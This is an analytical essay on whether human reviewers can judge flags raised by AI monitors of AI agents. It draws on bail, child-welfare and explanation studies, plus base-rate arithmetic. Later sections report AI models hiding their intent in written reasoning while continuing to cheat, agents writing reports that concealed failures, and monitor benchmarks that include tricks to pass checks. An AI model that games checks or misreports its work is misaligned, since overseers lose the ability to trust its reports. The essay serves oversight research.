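
Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the advice. They counted it as a mistake to release someone who then got into trouble, or to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records show the first kind of mistake, but nobody can observe the second.

The design avoids this problem because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without advice. Both groups should therefore contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. That share is unknown, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be requiring needless bail from fewer people in that group.

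The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests show how this works.

| Share of all cases in the group | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise and later rearrested | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released on a promise and not rearrested | 52.4% | 53.1% |

When the judge received the advice, the share of defendants who were released and later rearrested was about 1.1 percentage points lower. The share who were released and not rearrested was about 0.7 points higher, so needless bail must have fallen by about the same amount. Total errors were therefore just under 2 points lower, but with fewer than a thousand cases in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in errors. The advice also did not make the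 judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how well it would have done. Where the judge and the algorithm agreed, they would have made the same mistakes, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In most of these, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, so the records show who was right. In the rest, the algorithm recommended release and the judge set cash bail, so the records don't show what would have happened without bail. The researchers calculated the range by assuming the best outcome for all of those people, and then the worst.

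Even with that uncertainty, the algorithm alone would have required needless bail from more people than the judge did. How much this matters depends on how bad needless bail is compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. In the study's 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that, for missed court dates, the judge is clearly better than the algorithm if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. The trial gives no clear answer for someone who thinks preventing one violent crime is worth ten needless bail orders.

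The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to make the same decisions from the facts used to calculate the scores. It too required needless bail more often than the judge. But Llama 3 is now old and received only a list of facts, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full case file.

### Why better agreement did not bring better results

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when the court had the scores. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, for example, the share released on a promise fell from 58% to 45%. But the share of defendants rearrested did not change significantly (28% with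 the scores and 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, time in jail or racial gaps.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the scores did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County. The second is that cash bail seemed to change very little. They estimate that requiring bail, rather than releasing people on a promise, would prevent misconduct by only about 5% of defendants, and that the other 95% would behave the same either way. If the second explanation is right, even a judge who always knew when to override the algorithm could have prevented little misconduct.

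The judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm, and this result and the apparently opposite one from Angelova and colleagues can both be right because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only who was better at ranking people by risk. The Dane County analysis took the recommendations as they stood, including the county's choice about how much risk to accept. The county's formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A formula that ranked people well would still recommend a lot of needless bail if its threshold were too strict. A judge could therefore be worse than an algorithm at spotting risk but better at deciding how much of it to tolerate.

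### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Utah, where judges were stricter than the Public Safety Assessment. The trial covered 9,855 first-arrest cases in four counties. Judges decided online, without a hearing, using the charges, a short police statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. For about half of the defendants, chosen at random, they also saw the assessment.

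Judges who did not see the assessment set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they saw it. Among cases with a release recommendation, the rate fell from about 80% to 72%. Overall agreement with the tool rose from roughly 42% to 48%.

The Dane County judge was more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were much harsher, but seeing the tool's advice raised agreement with it by about 6 points in both places. The advice seems to have moved judges slightly closer to the tool in both cases, though they still often overrode it.

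In the Utah records, judges who overrode the unseen tool by setting cash bail may have noticed signs of risk that it missed. Among people whom the tool would have released, police later rearrested 14.0% of those who got cash bail and 9.8% of those whom the judge released. But bail itself can change what people do, for example by keeping them in jail or making them lose a job, and Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons can't show whether a decision was correct.

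They also argue that predicting trouble is the wrong test for many decisions. A risk score estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone, but not whether bail would keep that person out of trouble. On this view, a judge may be right not to set bail for a high-risk person if it would do no good. A reviewer faces a similar question when a monitor has correctly flagged misbehaviour but an investigation would accomplish nothing.

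### Child welfare staff who caught wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an override.

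For a time, a software fault fed some wrong inputs into the live system, so it displayed scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores so they could check whether the workers had treated the wrong scores differently from the right ones, even though nobody had told the workers which were which.

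The workers' decisions moved towards the scores after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Organisations hope for this when they put a person in charge of a machine. General distrust doesn't easily explain the pattern, because a worker who distrusted every score would have rejected right and wrong ones equally often.

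Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of the county's decisions and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits.

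In the first study, a wrong score was one that differed from what the software should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be misleading about a child, and the study doesn't show that workers would notice. In the second study, the smaller racial gap may be good in itself, but it doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate, and the findings on accuracy were less clear-cut.

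Even so, Allegheny is a serious challenge to anyone who concludes from the bail studies that people should just follow the algorithm. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, including what the caller had said, and could look at a family's history themselves. If the history was minor and the score was very high, they had a reason to doubt the score. The mid-Atlantic judges had only a report and a few minutes. Their algorithm was also working as intended, and it is harder to improve on a working tool than to catch a malfunction.

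### When overrides depend on who the person is

The Allegheny workers narrowed a racial gap, but overrides can also widen one. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an early study of Kentucky's 2011 law, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation of leniency for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Albright's later work, described above, traced most of the overall racial gap to differences between judges rather than to individual judges treating the two groups differently. Either way, two defendants with the same score and recommendation had different chances of benefiting from it.

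Virginia's sentencing score changed neither incarceration nor public safety overall, but Stevenson and Doleac found in 2019 that racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use it most. This can happen if judges are more willing to be lenient with some low-scoring people than with others.

A possible cause is that people accept advice more easily when it confirms a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) calls this selective adherence and tests it in the Netherlands with invented decisions about teachers' contracts. In one experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. They did so equally whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

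The effect did not appear in their next experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and the effect may be weaker or less reliable than it seemed in the earlier experiment. Neither experiment, nor a smaller one before them, found that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert.

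In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps among defendants of equal risk than the algorithm would have. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also more likely to be fairer, so accuracy and fairness need not conflict.

Reviewers of AI systems could override selectively without any prejudice about people. A reviewer who believes that one model is well behaved might dismiss flags on it that they would escalate for another. This saves time if the belief is right, but if it's wrong, the reviewer will dismiss good evidence because it is surprising.

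### What overrides need in order to help

Overrides can improve on a machine's decisions only if the person knows something useful that the machine doesn't. Otherwise the person is reweighing the same facts, usually less consistently. But extra information isn't enough, because the person also has to know which details matter. The worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the same reports as the better ones.

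People can learn this from feedback on their past decisions. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI, being told the correct answer after each case helps people learn which sources of information are reliable, and can also help them judge how accurate they and the AI are. Bail judges get little such feedback. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the people they released who then got into trouble, including facts about them that the algorithm doesn't use.

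Feedback on the defendants they released might help judges, but it would only show them whom they should have detained, so they might just become stricter. Better feedback would also include estimates of how defendants like the ones they jailed behaved when other judges released them. None of the court studies tested whether either kind of feedback improves overrides, so the argument for it relies on research in other settings.

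Some reviewers of AI flags can get useful information that the monitor lacked. For example, a reviewer who asks the engineer whether the agent was allowed to use the credential may learn something that was never in the transcript. But a reviewer who reads only an AI-written summary knows less than the monitor did, and is worse placed than the mid-Atlantic judges, who at least saw facts that their algorithm ignored. Feedback is probably scarcer than extra information, especially on dismissed flags. AI companies have an advantage over courts here, because they can re-examine a dismissed transcript, while a court can't go back and release a detained defendant to see what happens. But the companies have not published evidence that they routinely do this and tell the reviewer the result.

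## Do explanations change how far people defer?

In several experiments, written reasons made people accept a machine's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helped people reject wrong advice mainly when it made the mistake quick to see. Showing reviewers the reasons behind a flag may therefore not help them catch the monitor's mistakes, though Gaube and colleagues suggest that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

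### One flag in four forms

The agent repairing software used a deployment login. In this invented version of the case, the engineer had told it that it could do so if the tests needed it. The monitor missed that instruction, so the flag is a false alarm. A company could show the flag to a reviewer in four forms.

| Form | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Score | Suspicion: 82 out of 100 |
| Recommendation | Escalate this case |
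| Stated reasons | The agent used a deployment login that its task did not require and left this out of its final report, which suggests that it wanted to hide the access. |
| Evidence | The command with which the agent logged in, next to the engineer's instructions, one of which reads "use the deploy login if the tests need it" |

The score helps the reviewer decide which case to open first, but gives them nothing to check. The recommendation adds advice on what to do. Even if the reviewer learns nothing from it, it can change their decision by shifting the blame for a mistake. The stated reasons sound sensible, and the agent did use the login without reporting it, but only the evidence shows the reviewer, in a few seconds, that the agent had permission.

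### Reasons that raise agreement

Early studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions, but the machine in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who saw the AI's answers and explanations reached 75%. An explanation that merely persuaded them to copy the AI would have raised their scores, and they would have reached 87% by copying every answer.

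Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of the tasks, workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the AI got 65% right. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument.

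On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. People who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

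The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and so learned to rely on it less.

Researchers also tried showing people the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

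Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with answers from real language models. They gave 308 people difficult two-option questions, each with an answer, and half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two because right and wrong answers were equally common.

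| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both, but more so for right answers, so people became slightly more accurate even though they agreed with wrong answers more often. Giving sources without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points.

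Whether sources or explanations work better depends on how often the model is right. People who saw only an explanation did 4.8 points better on right answers than people who saw only sources, and 14.6 points worse on wrong ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the explanation gives higher overall accuracy when

4.8 × *p* > 14.6 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 75%, provided people respond the same way to a more accurate model. If a company's monitor is usually right, written reasons could therefore improve the reviewers' average accuracy while making them worse at catching the monitor's mistakes.

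### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on a machine when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks one flag in ten is wrong, and catching a wrong one saves an hour of needless investigation. Checking a flag then saves 6 minutes on average (10% of 60). The reviewer has a reason to check if it takes two minutes to compare two lines, but will probably just follow the flag if checking means reading a transcript for half an hour.

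Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits was reachable from the start of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. The route went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on a statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. It is good evidence that over-reliance fell, but it can't be read directly as a number of mistakes prevented.

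The researchers then gave people the same routes as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the drawing but took much longer to check, and people who received them over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried it. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers raised the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests that people over-relied partly because they chose to save effort.

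The mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations because the route always exposed the AI's mistake. A monitor that is wrong about a credential may give a one-sentence explanation that sounds as plausible as a correct one.

### Why some explanations can be checked and others cannot

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the mazes to mathematical problems that may take a very long time to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. An AI can do the long search, and a person can check the result.

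One review examined 29 study-task combinations to see whether people and an AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People and the AI together failed to beat both people alone and the AI alone in 21 of those. In the other three they beat both, but did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five combinations, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and people and the AI together beat both.

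This accounts for the beer reviews. The highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the review to find out whether it was positive. It also accounts for four tasks in the comparison in which people predicted reoffending or decided on pretrial detention. The explanations listed which facts about a defendant had counted most. Such a list can show that a tool gives great weight to age, but nobody can use it to check whether a particular defendant will reoffend, because the answer partly depends on things that have not happened yet.

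The comparison is a weaker test of the theory than it looks from the totals. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they counted only five that did. The maze experiments are better evidence because they changed how easy the explanation was to check while keeping the task the same.

Fok and Weld also point out that a machine can be right for the wrong reason. A monitor might flag a transcript because the agent seemed to hide its login, when the real problem is that the agent deleted a log file an hour later. A reviewer who checks the stated reason will find it false and may dismiss a correct flag. A reviewer who keeps looking has to start from the beginning, so the explanation saves no time.

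Their argument explains when people can catch a mistake better than it explains whether they will. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. People may also use what they find to support what they already believe, a confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues suspected in their freelancers.

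Reviewers also can't verify the answers to some questions about flags, such as whether an agent was deceptive, because that depends on why the agent acted as it did. A quoted command can prove that the agent used the login, and the engineer's message can prove that it had permission, but neither shows why the agent left the login out of its report.

If a reviewer cannot practically check a flag, following a monitor with an excellent record may be the sensible choice. Fok and Weld would call this appropriate even in the rare case that the flag is wrong, because they judge reliance by whether the machine was likely to do better than the person. A company still needs to count that case as over-reliance, but it should look for the cause in what it showed the reviewer.

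### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more convincing a wrong answer becomes when a bad argument accompanies it. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 statements from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. The statements were news headlines for some participants and trivia for others. The feedback labelled each statement "true" or "false", either with no explanation or with a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

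A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason for the label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were not misled any less. People believed false headlines less when the wrong reason did not logically support its conclusion, but this flaw made no significant difference for true headlines.

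Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They weren't necessarily better arguments, because an honest reason often supports what someone already thinks, which leaves little room for their rating to move. Comparing deceptive reasons with labels given without reasons is more informative, because the labels were equally wrong in both cases.

The researchers kept only GPT-3's better explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of selected arguments rather than typical ones. But current models write far better than GPT-3, and a monitor can have the same effect without intending to deceive, just by reaching a wrong conclusion and giving a plausible reason for it.

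A company could counter this by also showing reviewers the case against a flag. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. They could see which of the models' quotations from the story were genuine, so they could check evidence as well as compare arguments.

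That result is encouraging, but the questions were easier to debate than many flags would be. Each had one right answer, and one of the two models always argued for it. In the credential case, a model arguing for dismissal would help only if it found the engineer's instruction. If it missed the instruction and made up a plausible excuse for the agent, the reviewer would have two unreliable arguments instead of one.

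### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

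Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The analysis covers 199 people. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Think-first designs |
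|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No advice given | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The think-first designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also became less willing to follow the AI when it was right. A think-first design may therefore suit a company that considers the monitor's mistakes especially harmful.

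People rated the think-first designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system again, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses a review tool by asking its reviewers which one they prefer could easily end up with one that makes them less careful.

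A 30-second wait would add little time to the review of an AI flag, but a reviewer has to read the transcript to form an independent view of it. Reading 50 transcripts a week at half an hour each would take 25 hours. Even if the company hid the monitor's reasons, reviewers would still know its main opinion, because every case in the queue has a flag. To hide that too, the company would have to mix in transcripts that the monitor had not flagged.

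### The warnings that Wisconsin requires

Courts have tried something much cheaper. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing. It ruled that they could not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the report containing the score to carry written warnings:

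- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot see how the tool weighs each factor.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
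- Its developers designed it to help prison and probation staff, not to help judges choose sentences.

All five warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the tool in general, but none helps the judge work out whether the score is wrong about the person in court. A similar general warning did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight simulator, even though they had a much better way to check for errors.

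Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). Americans with jury experience judged real past cases with the help of a risk prediction. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying who went on to reoffend.

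This is evidence that a general warning can affect what people think without affecting what they do. It doesn't show how the warnings affect Wisconsin's judges, who are professionals and read them when deciding sentences rather than bail. Judges also see the same warnings in case after case and may soon stop reading them.

### What happens on average

Individual experiments can mislead because each uses its own task and display. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed every result in standard deviations to combine tests with different scoring systems.

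Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. They suggest that researchers should spend less time on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

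The results depended much more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one study that used the same design for different tasks, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

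Results varied widely around the average, and most of these experiments used older AI systems. The same researchers therefore built a follow-up that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

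Explanations look better in the new analysis, where they are associated with larger gains over people working alone. But they could produce such gains either by helping people judge the advice or simply by persuading them to follow an AI that was better than they were. If people had become better at telling good advice from bad, one would also expect larger gains over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such increase. They also warn that these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

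For AI oversight, the finding about relative skill is more worrying than the one about explanations, because reviewers who are worse than the monitor at judging the code have little basis for choosing which explanations to believe. Reviewers who are better at it than the monitor may improve on its flags with or without an explanation.

### Reading about an agent's work at second hand

The closest experiments to reviewing AI agents come from Microsoft Research. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that browses the web. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plan, its actions and its reasons for them. There was no monitor, so participants had to find any mistakes themselves.

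Each of the three studies had 12 participants. In the first, participants used the existing display and often missed small but important errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

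The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable, but a reasonable approach doesn't show that the agent carried out each step correctly.

For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than people using the old display, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they suggest that a clearer account of an agent's work can reassure people without helping them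 judge it more accurately.

The AI-written summaries that reviewers at Anthropic read are also accounts of an agent's work. They are closer to the monitor's stated reasons than to evidence, because a model chose what to include. Linking each sentence to the lines it describes would let a reviewer verify that sentence, but it would not show what the summary left out.

Quoted lines have the same weakness if a model chooses them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight language models find the decisions a user ought to check and the evidence for them. One part of the test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models saw only what came before the objection. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures of whether it found the right decision and evidence, even with a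 method that organised the record and improved most of the scores. A reviewer who sees only the lines such a monitor selects will often miss the ones that matter.

Reading the agent's own written reasoning avoids relying on the monitor's choice, but that reasoning can also be incomplete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had applied such a penalty deliberately in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks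 of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model learned to hide its intent while continuing to cheat, and they advise against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

A reviewer reading either model's reasoning after the penalty would have found fewer admissions and might have concluded that the model was behaving better. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. An admission in an agent's reasoning can be useful evidence of misbehaviour, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. A record of the commands the agent ran is a better place to check.

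*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by language models that were checking other models' work. Detailed accounts of how the work was done led some checkers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss more errors. People in most of the experiments above erred in the opposite direction, so a display that works well for an AI reviewer could still make a human one too trusting. This is a reason for caution about choosing a display by testing it on AI reviewers, even though they are cheaper than people.

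For the credential flag, the most useful display would show the agent's command next to the engineer's full instructions, both copied from the original record. The reviewer could then see within seconds that the agent had permission, and would have time left to consider why it never mentioned the login.

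## Do findings about judges apply to people who review AI flags?

Findings about judges apply only partly to reviewers of AI flags, mainly because serious misbehaviour by AI agents seems to be far rarer than missed court dates and new arrests among defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about one defendant in seven would have had one of these outcomes if judges had released everyone. If only one agent session in thousands contains misbehaviour, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms, and a reviewer who dismisses nearly all of its flags may be doing the job well.

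### A million sessions, 100 of them bad

In an invented example, a company's agents complete a million sessions and misbehave in 100 of them, a base rate of 0.01%. A monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. A filter then keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. A reviewer recognises 80% of the remaining real cases and mistakes 10% of the false alarms for real ones.

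| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the filter | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| After the reviewer | 65 | 20 | 76% |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's flags is right, because harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to 1. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of bad sessions the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, then

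share of flags that are right = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. Catching every bad session would raise the share only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarms would almost double it.

The same thing happens in medicine with less extreme numbers. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, gives the example of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It detects 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. At a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of the software's warnings are still false alarms.

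It detects 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. At a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its warnings are still false alarms.

Of the 100 bad sessions, the monitor misses 10, the filter discards 9 and the reviewer dismisses 16. A perfect monitor would raise the number caught from 65 to 72, and a perfect reviewer would raise it to 81. The reviewer matters most here only because it is the least accurate stage in this example, and companies have not published the real figure.

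A company also doesn't know its base rate, the share of sessions that are bad. With the same monitor and filter, about 4% of the remaining flags would be right if 10 sessions in a million were bad, and 80% would be right if 1,000 were. Reviewers should be far more sceptical in the first case, but they can't tell which case they are in without finding out whether a good number of flags were right.

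### When a flag is worth escalating

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *M* the cost of missing a real case and *C* the cost of escalating a false alarm. Escalating is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If the reviewer's own blame is out of proportion to these costs, the reviewer will escalate too much or too little.

The table applies the rule to a reviewer who knows only that the monitor raised a flag and has not yet read the transcript.

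| Cost of a missed case, compared with a needless escalation | Chance needed to escalate | Unfiltered flag (0.9% chance) | Filtered flag (29% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 33% | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 10 times | 9% | Dismiss | Escalate |
| 50 times | 2% | Dismiss | Escalate |
| 200 times | 0.5% | Escalate | Escalate |

Even when a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the reviewer should dismiss an unfiltered flag unless something in the transcript makes it more credible. At 200 times, the reviewer following the rule would escalate all 10,089 flags, which is more than any team could investigate. *C* would then rise, because each needless investigation would take the place of a more useful one.

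At half an hour per transcript, reading every unfiltered flag would take about 5,000 hours and find 72 real cases, or about 70 hours per case. Reading the filtered flags would take about 140 hours and find 65, or just over two hours per case. A reviewer who skims an unfiltered queue may therefore be using their time sensibly.

The reviewer in the example dismisses 196 of the 281 filtered flags, or 70%, and is right about 180 of them. Given the unfiltered flags, the same person would dismiss 89% and be wrong about only 18 of some 9,000 dismissals. This careful reviewer would look like someone who ignores the monitor if judged by the dismissal rate alone. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain, and researchers were able to show that most of those judges did worse than the algorithm. A much higher dismissal rate would not support the same conclusion about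 a reviewer.

### How accurate monitors are

The monitor in the example is better than those in a public test. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 language models 3,010 responses to judge. Half contained misbehaviour, such as insecure code, an answer changed to match a misleading hint, or a trick to pass a check without doing the task. Each of these was paired with a harmless response to the same request.

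In one version of the test, the model gave only a verdict. In the other, it also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. The results for four of the models were:

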